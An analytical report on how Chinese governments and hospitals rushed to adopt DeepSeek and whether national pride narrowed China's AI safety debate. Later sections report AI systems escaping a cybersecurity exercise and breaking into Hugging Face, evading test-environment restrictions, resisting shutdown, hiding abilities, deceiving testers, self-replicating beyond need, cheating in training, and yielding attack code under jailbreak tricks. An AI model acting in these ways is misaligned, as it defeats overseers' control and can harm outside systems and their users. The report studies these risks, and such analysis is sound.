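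Suppliers know whether customers reorder, and it is against their interests to admit when customers don't, so such admissions are good evidence about the machines. They are weaker evidence about the use of DeepSeek as a whole, because a city can use the model through a cloud service, and a district that has bought enough servers has no reason to order more three months later.

### Forty-eight of the top hundred hospitals

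The best evidence on hospitals comes from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*. They searched the websites and WeChat accounts of the hospitals in a 2023 ranking of China's top 100, on 20 May 2025 and again on 28 June. They found 58 DeepSeek models in 48 hospitals across 18 provinces. The Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University announced the first on 10 February, three weeks after R1's release.

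About a third of China's leading hospitals had announced DeepSeek systems by 10 March. The paper's abstract says DeepSeek spread to 37 hospitals within a month, but the detailed results list 37 installations in 33 hospitals. The second count is probably correct, since several hospitals had more than one installation.

Researchers were much slower to test DeepSeek than hospitals were to install it. Jiang and colleagues found 27 studies that tested DeepSeek on clinical cases. The first appeared on 28 February, only two appeared before April, and 20 came out after May. None of them tested a system that a hospital had installed.

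| | 58 hospital installations | 27 published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Used for, or tested on, diagnosis | 35 | 8 |
| Used for, or tested on, treatment and medication advice | 23 | 7 |
| Reported accuracy in diagnosis | 90–100% | 62–92.5% |
| Reported accuracy in treatment advice | 85–95% | 63.9–87% |
| Mention hallucination as a risk | 5 | 2 |
| Mention inappropriate recommendations as a risk | 1 | 13 |

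Hospitals disclosed little about how they had checked these systems. They clearly indicated that they had assessed 21 of the 58 models before use, and gave results for 13. They did not describe the test cases or scoring method for any of them. They reported measuring little besides accuracy. No hospital reported checking whether the answers were complete, came from sources that a doctor could verify, or were equally good for different groups of patients.

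Hospitals mentioned risks and ways of dealing with them for only five models, and only five of the 48 hospitals described any safeguards. All five hospitals said they selected their training data carefully, two updated it, and one traced the sources of the model's answers. Only one stated that a physician had final responsibility, and one had a standard procedure for using DeepSeek with patients. On paper, Futian's document formatter had a clearer chain of responsibility than most of these clinical systems. Fudan University's children's hospital had a framework for monitoring the system but published no details.

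The gap in accuracy does not prove that hospitals exaggerated. A hospital may adapt a model to one disease and test it on its own records, which should produce better scores than a general test. The published studies were also small, with a median of 21 cases, and most used invented patients. Some hospitals may have run careful but unpublished evaluations. Jiang and colleagues doubt that many did, because the first installations came so soon after R1's release. They also point out that an announcement does not show how much doctors used a system, and that less prominent hospitals may have been even less careful.

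Counts of hospitals using DeepSeek vary because they cover different institutions and dates. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (Chen and Miao, 2025) covered large hospitals up to late February. The *South China Morning Post* reported at least 300 hospitals of all kinds by early March, and The Wire China cites a count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May. Chen and Miao also praised a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of following up patients after treatment. The Wire China describes a hospital in Xuzhou where robots phone patients and finish in 10 minutes what used to take staff seven hours. That is 42 times faster, so the 40-fold figure may well be this one hospital's claim about automated phone calls.

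### Doctors who wanted to slow down

In April 2025, researchers in China warned in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, that hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". They included Wong Tien Yin, an eye specialist and the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools. *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025), a *South China Morning Post* report in The Star, called the paper a rare voice of caution.

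Wong and the other researchers feared that doctors would come to rely on plausible but false answers, and that careful doctors would lose time checking them in urgent cases. They also pointed out that a hospital that keeps the model on its own servers protects patients' records from outside companies but becomes responsible for its own cybersecurity, which many hospitals aren't equipped to handle. Patients in poorly served areas could get medical advice from a phone with no doctor to correct it.

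Wong told The Wire China that China needs medical AI, while for countries with stronger health systems it is an optional extra. A 2020 study found that as few as a fifth of village clinicians could correctly diagnose unstable angina, a common heart condition. But Wong worries that a tragic accident could destroy trust in the technology and set it back by years.

Research on Ernie Bot, Baidu's chatbot, supports both sides of that position. The chatbot correctly diagnosed asthma and unstable angina 77% of the time, compared with 25% for physicians in the small city of Luohe. It also ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed unsuitable drugs at alarming rates. Patients with poor access to care might be better off with such a system, but only if somebody checks its prescriptions.

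Since 2022, China's national regulations on online medicine had banned prescriptions generated automatically by AI, and Hunan province repeated the ban in February 2025, during the rush to install DeepSeek. In November 2024 the National Healthcare Security Administration said that AI could not replace a physician's diagnosis, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Integration Gives China’s Health Care Stocks Shot In the Arm* (2025). But these rules mostly limit what AI may do on its own. Jiang and colleagues found that China's general rules on generative AI place most duties on the companies that supply a model and few on the hospitals that install it. A hospital could therefore obey the ban on automatic prescriptions and still have its doctors consult an untested model.

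### Companies join in

China's largest technology companies adopted DeepSeek even though it competed with their own models. Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all offered it through their cloud services, as Shenzhen Government Online noted, starting in the first days of February. In mid-February Tencent began testing R1 in WeChat's search. On 16 February Baidu, which had spent years developing its own model, Ernie, announced that it would add DeepSeek to its search engine.

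The three state telecoms operators also connected DeepSeek to their services in early February. BYD announced on 10 February that it would use the model alongside its driver-assistance system, and other carmakers followed. Within three weeks of R1's release, the state-owned Ningbo Zhoushan Port reported that it was using DeepSeek at its gates to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals. R1 can only read text, so other software must have done the recognising.

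A company could profit from announcing that it used DeepSeek before the system did any work. More than 30 healthcare firms in mainland China had added DeepSeek's models by 10 March, and shares connected with medical AI rose sharply. Shares in Berry Genomics, which had told investors about its use of DeepSeek in February, rose more than 71%. Shares in Guangzhou LBP Medicine nearly doubled in a month, although the company had not announced any partnership with DeepSeek. Investors were evidently buying medical AI stocks in general, which gave even firms loosely connected with the field a reason to mention the model.

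Jonathan Liu, a medical industry consultant in Beijing, told The Wire China that leading hospitals do not usually pay for AI services. Companies work for them for free, he said, and then use their names to win paying customers. Liu was describing medical AI in general, but DeepSeek's popularity with the top 100 hospitals looks less impressive if some of them did not pay for it.

### Beijing's corrections

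Chinese experts urged caution almost from the start, often in state media. In late February, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences advised governments to determine whether they needed AI services and could afford them before installing any. Wu Shenkuo of the Internet Society of China warned in a Xinhua report on the rush that governments could become too dependent on such systems. The warnings concerned waste, data and mistakes, not the frontier AI risks that worry safety specialists. Official media still printed this criticism of DeepSeek's use while the celebrations continued.

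At a conference on urban policy in July, Xi Jinping questioned whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars, and state media published his comments. He was talking about industrial investment, where the waste was already visible. Developers, including a textile manufacturer and an MSG producer, had announced more than 500 data centres in 2023 and 2024, and many of the finished ones stood unused. Xi did not mention DeepSeek, and installing a chatbot costs far less than building a data centre, but local officials were copying each other in both cases.

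On 10 October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's main economic planner) addressed the government installations in their *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). They warned departments against "digital formalism". Formalism is the party's word for doing things for show. The agencies listed its symptoms as blindly chasing technological leadership, building the same system twice, failing to manage systems once built, and forcing staff to use tools that don't help them. The suppliers Leiphone quoted had described much the same behaviour a few months earlier.

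The agencies told provinces to run models centrally and share them. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the system of the government above them and not build their own. Models were allowed only to support officials. Departments had to warn users of the models' limits, label what the models produced and check answers given to the public. For common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should use only products that had been tested on the market and registered with the regulator.

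Eight months after the rush began, Beijing still wanted more AI in government, but with fewer separate copies of it. The same guidance suggests 13 uses for large models, from form-filling to drone patrols and predicting market risks, and encourages departments to experiment with AI agents. It does not recommend DeepSeek or any other supplier.

### What was still running in 2026

By February 2026, governments in every province-level region of China were using large models, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Its examples include a neighbourhood management system in Beijing's Changping district that had connected to DeepSeek. But the academy also says governments choose different models for different jobs, so DeepSeek was not necessarily running in every region.

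Futian was still using its AI "employees" in 2026. On 6 March the district released version 2.0, which it presented as a change from an assistant that answers questions to an agent that carries out tasks (Wei, 2026, *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0*). It runs on a local adaptation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that had become hugely popular in China that winter. When someone applies to change a health permit, the system can download and review seven types of document within minutes, which used to take staff up to a working day. An official then considers the system's assessment.

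OpenClaw needs a language model to run, and neither Wei nor Chen Hong (2026), in *AI assists smart governance in Futian*, identifies the one Futian uses. The district may have kept DeepSeek or replaced it. The new version also does not fit official policy well. Futian is at the same administrative level as a county, which should not normally build its own system, and its publicity praised the agents' "autonomous decision-making" although both its own rules and the national guidance allow agents only to support decisions. But the guidance applies "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions, and Futian's reputation for innovation put it in a good position to claim one.

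Much less is known about hospitals. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed medical staff at 102 institutions across all 31 of mainland China's province-level regions about using DeepSeek to write clinical records. They still wrote that there is limited real-world evidence on how Chinese clinicians use and regard open models. No one has repeated the search of the top 100 hospitals to see how many of the 58 models are still in use.

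### Pride, price or imitation

Officials explained their choice in practical terms. Wang Yaowen, deputy head of Shenzhen's government data bureau, cited simpler procedures, a better business environment and support for industry. These statements don't rule out patriotism as a motive, since officials would be unlikely to give pride as a reason for buying software.

A low price made the rush possible but doesn't explain its timing. V3 had been free since late December 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen models had been free for longer. Yet Jiang and colleagues found no DeepSeek installation in a top hospital before 10 February, and all 26 installations with a stated version used R1. The holiday accounts for part of the delay, but the timing also depended on either R1's better reasoning or its sudden fame.

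R1's abilities did matter to people who tested it. Shanghai United Imaging Intelligence, a medical imaging company, had R1 and Qwen rate how well 100 lymphoma patients were responding to treatment. R1 was right 63% of the time and Qwen 44%, though the company's chief scientist still saw a large gap between the models and doctors. American cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, offered R1 to their customers in January, and BMW announced in April that it would put DeepSeek in its cars in China. Chinese patriotism can't have motivated these companies. But most Chinese offices and hospitals installed R1 too quickly to have compared it with other models, so they were probably relying on its reputation.

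Pride and imitation are hardest to separate where that reputation is concerned. Jiang and colleagues, drawing on the *JAMA* paper, suggest that excitement on social media put pressure on hospitals to adopt DeepSeek or look technologically backward. Fear of backwardness has long been part of Chinese nationalism, but in this case the hospitals were afraid of falling behind other hospitals. National celebration could have made DeepSeek the thing to copy, and local rivalry could have pushed hospitals to adopt it.

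Procurement records would help separate the two. If buyers asked for DeepSeek by name when a cheaper Chinese model met the same specification, they were paying extra for its fame. If they kept renewing it after rivals caught up, habit or loyalty would be a more likely reason than quality. Officials who choose these systems could also take part in an experiment like Cheng's, with different national labels on the same model. Logs of daily use would show which systems people needed, but nobody has published such logs, the procurement records or an experiment of this kind.

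The OpenClaw craze is the closest thing to a natural test of whether local governments rushed to install DeepSeek because it was Chinese. OpenClaw was invented by a foreigner, yet some of the same governments promoted it just as quickly. In March 2026 Longgang, the first district in Shenzhen to install DeepSeek, offered free help with setting up OpenClaw and subsidies for one-person companies. A high-tech district in Wuxi, another early DeepSeek city, drafted plans for support of up to 5 million yuan per recipient. Futian's contractor did find a national angle, saying that its agents were, as far as it knew, the first of their kind in Chinese government.

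## Whether the celebration left less room for safety voices

The Chinese experts who criticised the rush to install DeepSeek mostly worried about waste, leaked data and wrong answers, and hardly mentioned frontier AI risk. This fits a broader claim that national pride in 2025 left less room for China's safety voices, meaning the scientists, advisers, organisations and officials who publicly warn of severe harm from advanced AI. The claim sounds plausible because a warning that AI might escape human control is unwelcome while the country is celebrating its AI, and the Chinese state can suppress unwelcome warnings.

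If pride narrowed the debate, there should be evidence of it after January 2025. Censors could have deleted warnings, officials and editors could have stopped inviting the people who gave them, official documents could have given less attention to frontier risk, or safety advocates could have kept their platforms but toned down what they said. Each of these needs a comparison with 2024, because if officials ignored a warning both before and after R1, the celebration did not reduce its influence on them.

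Having room to speak is also different from having influence, since a professor can warn of catastrophe on state television without changing what ministries do. Most of the evidence that the celebration left less room for safety voices concerns their influence, while most of the evidence against this concerns whether they could still speak.

### Growth came first

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. It found that since R1 the leadership had increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth, and was pushing to spread it through the economy and make China self-sufficient in it. The people most worried about catastrophic risk were a minority among those who shaped AI policy.

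The legislature's annual meeting in March 2025 followed the same order of priorities. Liang Wenfeng had commented on a draft of the premier's work report in January. The final version gave new attention to large models and AI that controls robots, but did not address AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, so a general AI law was still a long way off. Concordia did not find this surprising at a meeting devoted to the economy. It also noted that the National Development and Reform Commission had for the first time mentioned building safety and ethics into AI research.

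The laboratories seem to have had similar priorities more than a year later. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a set of rules to comply with, and seldom as a research priority. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that safety in practice meant security and control of information, and developers already found the rules burdensome.

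Several of those developers argued that American chip controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power will skimp on testing. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but they were also conceding that testing is among the first things such a laboratory cuts.

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) reaches a similar view from Washington. Lee writes that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate is about control against speed. China's security agencies want to keep control of information and social order, and its industrial ministries want people to adopt AI as quickly as possible. The government's "AI+" plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027. Specialists in frontier risk appear to have far less authority than either group, and a Chinese developer has more to fear from a model giving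 a politically sensitive answer than from a distant catastrophe.

These accounts agree on how much priority safety had, but they don't show that the priority had fallen. Graylin has no comparable conversations from 2024, and Lee describes a long-standing division of power. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan's 2025 history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment traces the priority given to content control to the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that regulators wrote between 2020 and 2022. On 24 December 2024, before R1's release, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, pledged to fund safety teams, test their models and study frontier risks. If they still saw safety as a matter of compliance in 2026, the most likely explanation is that most of them already saw it that way when they signed.

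### CnAISDA

Xue Lan introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, three weeks after R1 came out. Andrew Yao gave the keynote. The association linked eight existing institutions: Tsinghua University, Peking University, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two government think tanks. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who runs a security centre at Tsinghua, announced the association at another event in Paris and in a newspaper column, where Fu wrote that it had government support.

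Chinese state media covered the launch extensively, as Concordia notes, in the same weeks that they were celebrating DeepSeek. This is good evidence that the celebration did not shut safety voices out, since officials could have postponed the launch if the mood after R1 had made the subject unwelcome. It is weaker evidence that R1 helped those voices, because their work had started long before. Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national safety institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and Zeng Yi showed a slide naming a very similar network at the United Nations that September. By then, groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for the role.

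CnAISDA, the body they let go ahead, was modest. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute started with £50 million a year, now has over 100 full-time staff, and tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in discussions abroad, and that it was not set up to test models at home. They suspect the party backed it largely to get a seat in those discussions.

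The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. But CnAISDA used its strongest language in both. The document it presented in Paris calls for early warnings about AI systems that could bring "catastrophic or existential risks", and the Chinese text uses the same two adjectives.

The association's outward focus could suggest that safety voices had less room if officials had taken away planned powers, but there is no evidence that they did. Its loose structure was also common at the time, as Canada, France and India had all built their safety institutes out of existing organisations. In China, this approach also meant the government did not have to choose between Beijing and Shanghai.

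CnAISDA's members became more capable over the following year. Paul Triolo, who also visited the 2026 conference, thought foreigners had been wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese safety institute, because Beijing was building a network. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was developing the systems for testing models, while Zeng's institute and Tsinghua studied which risks to test for. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to a company's unreleased model. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

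### State television and the Shanghai conference

As far as the public record shows, no prominent safety voice lost a post or a platform because of the DeepSeek celebrations. Concordia AI held a forum on frontier and agentic AI safety during the 2026 Shanghai conference. Xue Lan took part, as did the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about loss of control. The archive of *AI Safety in China* shows that Concordia, the consultancy that produces it, also launched a new version of its risk monitoring service at the conference. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold.

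State television gave the subject a much larger audience that September. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity exercise and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When a United Nations scientific panel published a briefing on the incident, CCTV ran a long report on how countries could jointly guard against such risks. Zeng, by then a chair professor at Renmin University, explained that the agents had meant no harm but had learned unacceptable ways of reaching a goal, which he called the real risk of AI. CCTV also relayed Bengio's warning to the UN Security Council that loss of control was moving from theory to reality.

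Another guest, Liu Dian of Fudan University, had greeted R1 as a sign of a new world order. Liu now told viewers that an agent could in theory attack a city's traffic lights. Evidently, people who took pride in Chinese AI could also worry about agents.

A month later Xinhua Daily Telegraph published a commentary by Hu Naying, a safety official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is a founding member of CnAISDA. Hu wrote that recent incidents did not prove AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious. But CAICT had found in tests that some frontier models, under particular conditions, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu called for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and pointed out that writing "do not go online" in a prompt does not replace disconnecting the network.

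The two incidents that CCTV described at length both involved OpenAI, and Hu named no company, though a Chinese case was available. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment. Safety voices clearly had room to warn about AI in general and American AI in particular. Neither example shows that they could give the same warnings about a national champion, by name and on state television. It isn't clear that anyone could have done so in 2024 either, when China had fewer models worth worrying about.

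The record also over-represents people with official protection. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng are eminent, well connected and useful to the government abroad. If a junior researcher decided in February 2025 that it was a bad moment to publish a gloomy article, that decision would not appear in the record.

### Loss of control in official documents

Xi Jinping discussed AI risk at least twice in the three months after R1's release. On 28 February 2025, eleven days after his meeting with entrepreneurs, he told the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, that AI safety was a critical part of national security. The Politburo grouped it with disaster prevention, food and drug safety and cybersecurity. A revised national emergency plan issued that week also added AI to the risks that officials should monitor. At a Politburo study session on AI in April, Xi warned of unprecedented risks and called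 for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

These statements are hard to interpret because *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Later remarks were more specific. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that Premier Li Qiang said people should always control AI. Xi attended the conference for the first time in July 2026 and said AI should "always remain under human control".

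In 2021 a science ministry advisory committee chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. Five years later President Xi used nearly the same words at China's biggest AI gathering. This doesn't prove that Xue persuaded Xi, since the idea is obvious and a party leader has his own reasons to like the word "control". Lee asks whose control Xi has in mind. Still, the wording spread from an expert committee to the head of state during the same period when national pride was supposed to be pushing it out.

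The *AI Safety Governance Framework* provides the best before-and-after comparison. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version every September since 2024 under the internet regulator's guidance. The first came out four months before R1.

| Version | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | A possible future in which AI obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with people for control |
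| 2.0, September 2025 | Adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence that comes before these steps, and a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Keeps the principle and applies it to AI agents; adds reported cases of models resisting shutdown, hiding their abilities and breaking into outside systems |

An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle added in 2025 was meant to guard against threats to human survival. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went further, stating that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, or helping to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction would exceed human control. It listed models that deceive their testers among present-day risks. The principle on loss of control now includes the monitoring, warning and emergency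 systems that Xi had asked for in April 2025.

TC260 also criticised openness, the quality official media had most admired in DeepSeek. It noted that people can remove the safeguards from an open-source model, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It criticised closed models too, because outsiders cannot check their safeguards. Under the same heading of *anquan*, the document that takes loss of control most seriously also lists the danger that "certain countries" would use export controls to cut off the supply of chips, and so treats American trade policy as a safety risk.

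The framework is not law. An October 2025 Carnegie Endowment analysis of version 2.0 called it a useful sign of how China's policy community thinks and a possible preview of binding standards. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed by CCTV about version 3.0, compared it to a ruler that regulators could use to measure a company. State media did not always report the alarming parts. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the new version's main points, covers testing, compliance and the division of responsibility between government and industry, but does not mention AI escaping human control.

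Official documents gave frontier risk more space after R1, but they did not always treat it as urgent, and the added attention placed very little burden on AI companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it judged this unlikely to happen soon. Late in 2025 the legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law without creating new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

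### Whether the advocates toned down their warnings

Safety advocates may have kept their platforms by becoming more agreeable. Yao seems the clearest example. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In Paris seven months later, according to Concordia, his keynote highlighted the growing number of technical safety teams in China.

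One speech before R1 and one after are too few to show a trend. The second was more comfortable for the government, but Yao gave it at the launch of an organisation in front of foreigners, an occasion for describing what one's country is doing about a problem. He was also speaking for an association whose launch document used the word "existential".

Fu Ying's column of February 2025 is a better candidate, because it dealt with the subject of the celebrations. Fu argued that open-source AI is in some ways safer than the closed systems of Western companies because more people can find its faults, though she accepted that it is easier to misuse. She disagreed with Bengio, who has warned that releasing ever more powerful models openly could end in catastrophe. Her argument suited China, whose companies were among the world's leading open-source developers and whose newspapers were praising DeepSeek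 for its openness, but it is also common among software engineers everywhere. Without an earlier column in which Fu took the other side, nobody can say that R1 changed her mind or emphasis.

Zeng's language did change. In 2023 he warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might lead to human extinction. On CCTV in 2026 he talked about agents that might search a viewer's computer or phone for the answer to a problem. That harm is smaller but far more immediate, and he was responding to an event that had just happened. He still treated loss of control as possible, saying that it depends on how well people prepare.

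Calls to slow AI development are missing from the official conversation. When several American AI leaders made such calls in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". That same month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. He started with political security and recommended stronger party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology. Neither his essay nor Hu's October commentary recommended slowing down. A Chinese expert who asks for testing, monitoring and international rules is asking for what the leadership says it wants, but one who asked DeepSeek to stop training would be in a very different position. None of the leading safety voices appears to have made that demand of a Chinese company before R1, so the celebration can't explain its absence.

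### A baseline from Weibo

Ordinary users might have felt the pressure more than professors did. The best evidence on them is Zhang Bei's study of 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics. Posts that raised existential worries or questions of justice drew up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts that followed official policy. So before the celebrations, gloomy and critical posts about AI could stay online.

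The gap of 7.3 is the largest that Zhang found. People also engage with posts they disagree with. The study could include only posts that censors left up, so it doesn't measure how many they removed.

Its greatest limitation for this question is that the data end in January 2025, the month of R1's release and before the celebration took hold on Weibo, so they can't show what the celebration did. If a similar sample from the following months showed a much smaller gap, that would be the most direct evidence yet that room for safety voices had narrowed, particularly if the number of critical posts had fallen too. A gap of the same size would count strongly against it. Without such a sample, Zhang's result is mainly a reason to doubt that the Chinese public needed protecting from the topic or was uninterested in it.

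### Other reasons for putting safety second

China's weak economy gave officials a strong reason to favour growth regardless of DeepSeek. Economic growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the government stopped publishing the figure for a time. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups also fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, despite the excitement about R1.

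Officials had also begun to relax well before January 2025, when people began to speak of DeepSeek and national destiny. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed making developers guarantee that everything their models learned from or produced was true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Scholars and companies objected, and by July the regulator had softened the rules and given development and safety equal weight. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan used a party saying, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, in the title of an analysis at the time. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that Chinese academics still debated AI governance intensely in late 2025, but that the government had grown more cautious about new laws and many of the debates seemed to have little effect on policy.

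The shift in US AI policy is the alternative explanation that is hardest to separate from national pride, because it began on the day R1 was released. Donald Trump took office that day, 20 January 2025, and within hours cancelled the Biden administration's main order on AI. The director of the American AI safety institute resigned soon afterwards. At the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance said that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". France and India had set up their own safety institutes in January without discussing whether AI might become hard to control.

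A Chinese official who wanted to put growth first in February 2025 could therefore point to DeepSeek's success, the state of the economy or the example of the United States, and the timing alone doesn't show which of these mattered. The American retreat deprived CnAISDA of its most important potential partner, but it also left a gap that China could fill by sounding responsible. China sent a vice-premier to the Paris summit, after sending only a vice-minister to Bletchley, and it signed the final statement when the United States and Britain did not.

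Outside events probably also explain much of the later rise in attention. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, credits Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, with putting safety back on the agenda between the two governments. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Fu's centre in Tsinghua, told CCTV that dangers once discussed through imagined scenarios now had real cases to investigate. The prominence of safety in 2026 is therefore poor evidence about the mood of early 2025, though it does show that if pride had suppressed discussion of safety, the effect did not last.

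### Whether confidence makes regulation easier

Singer and Sheehan give a reason to expect that the celebration left more room for safety voices. They divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into periods and find that the government loosens control when it believes China is technologically weak and tightens it when it believes China is strong. Leaders thought China had caught up in AI by 2020, and a crackdown on technology companies followed. ChatGPT then revealed how far behind the country was, and regulators eased their controls. If this pattern held, R1 should have brought more regulation, because a government that believes its companies can win is less afraid of burdening them.

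Singer and Sheehan argue that technological confidence and economic growth had previously risen and fallen together, which made policy fairly predictable. In 2025 they diverged for the first time, when DeepSeek raised confidence while the economy was weak. The theory has a weakness here, because if the two had always moved together before, nobody can tell which of them drove policy. The history also contains only one complete swing from loose policy to strict and back.

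The early signs that Singer and Sheehan cite are mixed. Regulators adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content in mid-March 2025, but that was only eight weeks after R1, so they must have started preparing the rules before its release. The reported travel restrictions on DeepSeek's staff were meant to protect secrets. Neither measure has much to do with frontier risk, and a more confident government may simply become stricter about politics. Singer and Sheehan even suggest that tighter control could hurt safety work, because companies that had been fairly free to set their own policies on frontier risk might now wait to see what the party wanted. If national pride did leave less room for safety voices, it is more likely that companies stopped volunteering opinions because the party was watching them more closely than that the public became hostile to pessimists.

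DeepSeek's success also gave the safety voices a better argument than they had in 2024. While the most capable models were all American, a Chinese leader could regard loss of control as a foreign problem that a national firewall would keep out. After R1, as Singer and colleagues point out, a dangerous system might appear first in a Chinese laboratory. The Politburo asked for monitoring and emergency systems within three months.

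In May 2026 regulators issued more specific guidelines on AI agents, which require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, name "operational loss of control" as a risk, and leave final decisions to users. Confidence probably wasn't the reason for them. In September Chen Yixin warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, which suggests that China felt vulnerable. If Singer and Sheehan's pattern still held, that feeling should have led the government to relax its rules to help Chinese companies catch up. Instead it tightened some of them, probably because it now saw powerful AI as a security threat as well as a contest China might lose.

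## How DeepSeek's safety was discussed inside China

By 2026 Chinese experts were warning on state television about AI in general and about American AI by name. Chinese institutions also criticised DeepSeek, even though official media had spent 2025 presenting the company's success as the nation's. They did so mostly in technical reports that few ordinary users would read. The discussion became more open in September 2026, when DeepSeek described how its AI agents had cheated during training and a Chinese technology outlet reported this to a wider audience.

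### Tests in Shanghai

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported tests of 18 models from seven Chinese and foreign developers, including DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 and May 2025 update of R1. For each danger, the state-backed laboratory proposed a "yellow line", at which a developer should add safeguards, and a "red line", at which it should stop developing or releasing the model. None of the 18 models crossed a red line.

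R1 came close to human experts in a test relevant to biological weapons. Given a failed laboratory procedure and a list of possible remedies, it chose correctly 76.9% of the time, the best score of any model. Experts scored 79% and V3 scored 48.1%. R1 did much worse when it had to find a planted error without a list of answers, scoring 20.9% against 38.4% for experts and 45.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini. The laboratory worries about this skill because it helps with difficult biological work, whether the goal is a vaccine or a weapon.

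The laboratory also ran two experiments on whether models would deceive people while helping to develop other AI systems. It suggested that any model scoring below 0.8 out of 1 needed attention. In one experiment, models answered questions. Only R1 scored below 0.8, and the laboratory recommended further monitoring. In the other, models judged the safety of material, as they might in real AI development, and nearly all scored close to 1.

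In its opening summary, the laboratory nevertheless states that no model crossed the yellow line for this danger. Only DeepSeek benefited from this leniency, which the laboratory allowed because it considered the second experiment more realistic. It was hardly protecting the company, since it discussed R1's poor score openly in the body of the study.

The laboratory's findings were worse for Alibaba than for DeepSeek. It asked agents to keep an overloaded online service running, without telling them to copy themselves, and gave each model ten attempts. Three of Alibaba's models copied themselves every time and tended to start more copies than the job required. The two Anthropic models never started more copies than they needed. The laboratory concluded that Alibaba's Qwen models posed the greatest risk of uncontrolled copying, so a state-backed institute could evidently name a leading Chinese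 firm when publishing alarming findings.

### Attack code from open models

On 24 November 2025, CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). According to Concordia AI, the testers checked for ordinary faults, such as broken or invented code, and for misuse. They had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain what code does.

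People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when testers used more advanced tricks to get past the safeguards, and resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes 53.7% of the time. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable".

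Concordia gives these figures for the three companies together, so its account doesn't show whether a DeepSeek model was among the two that CAICT rated high-risk. CAICT may have combined the figures to avoid embarrassing any one company, or Concordia may have done so just to shorten a 58-page report.

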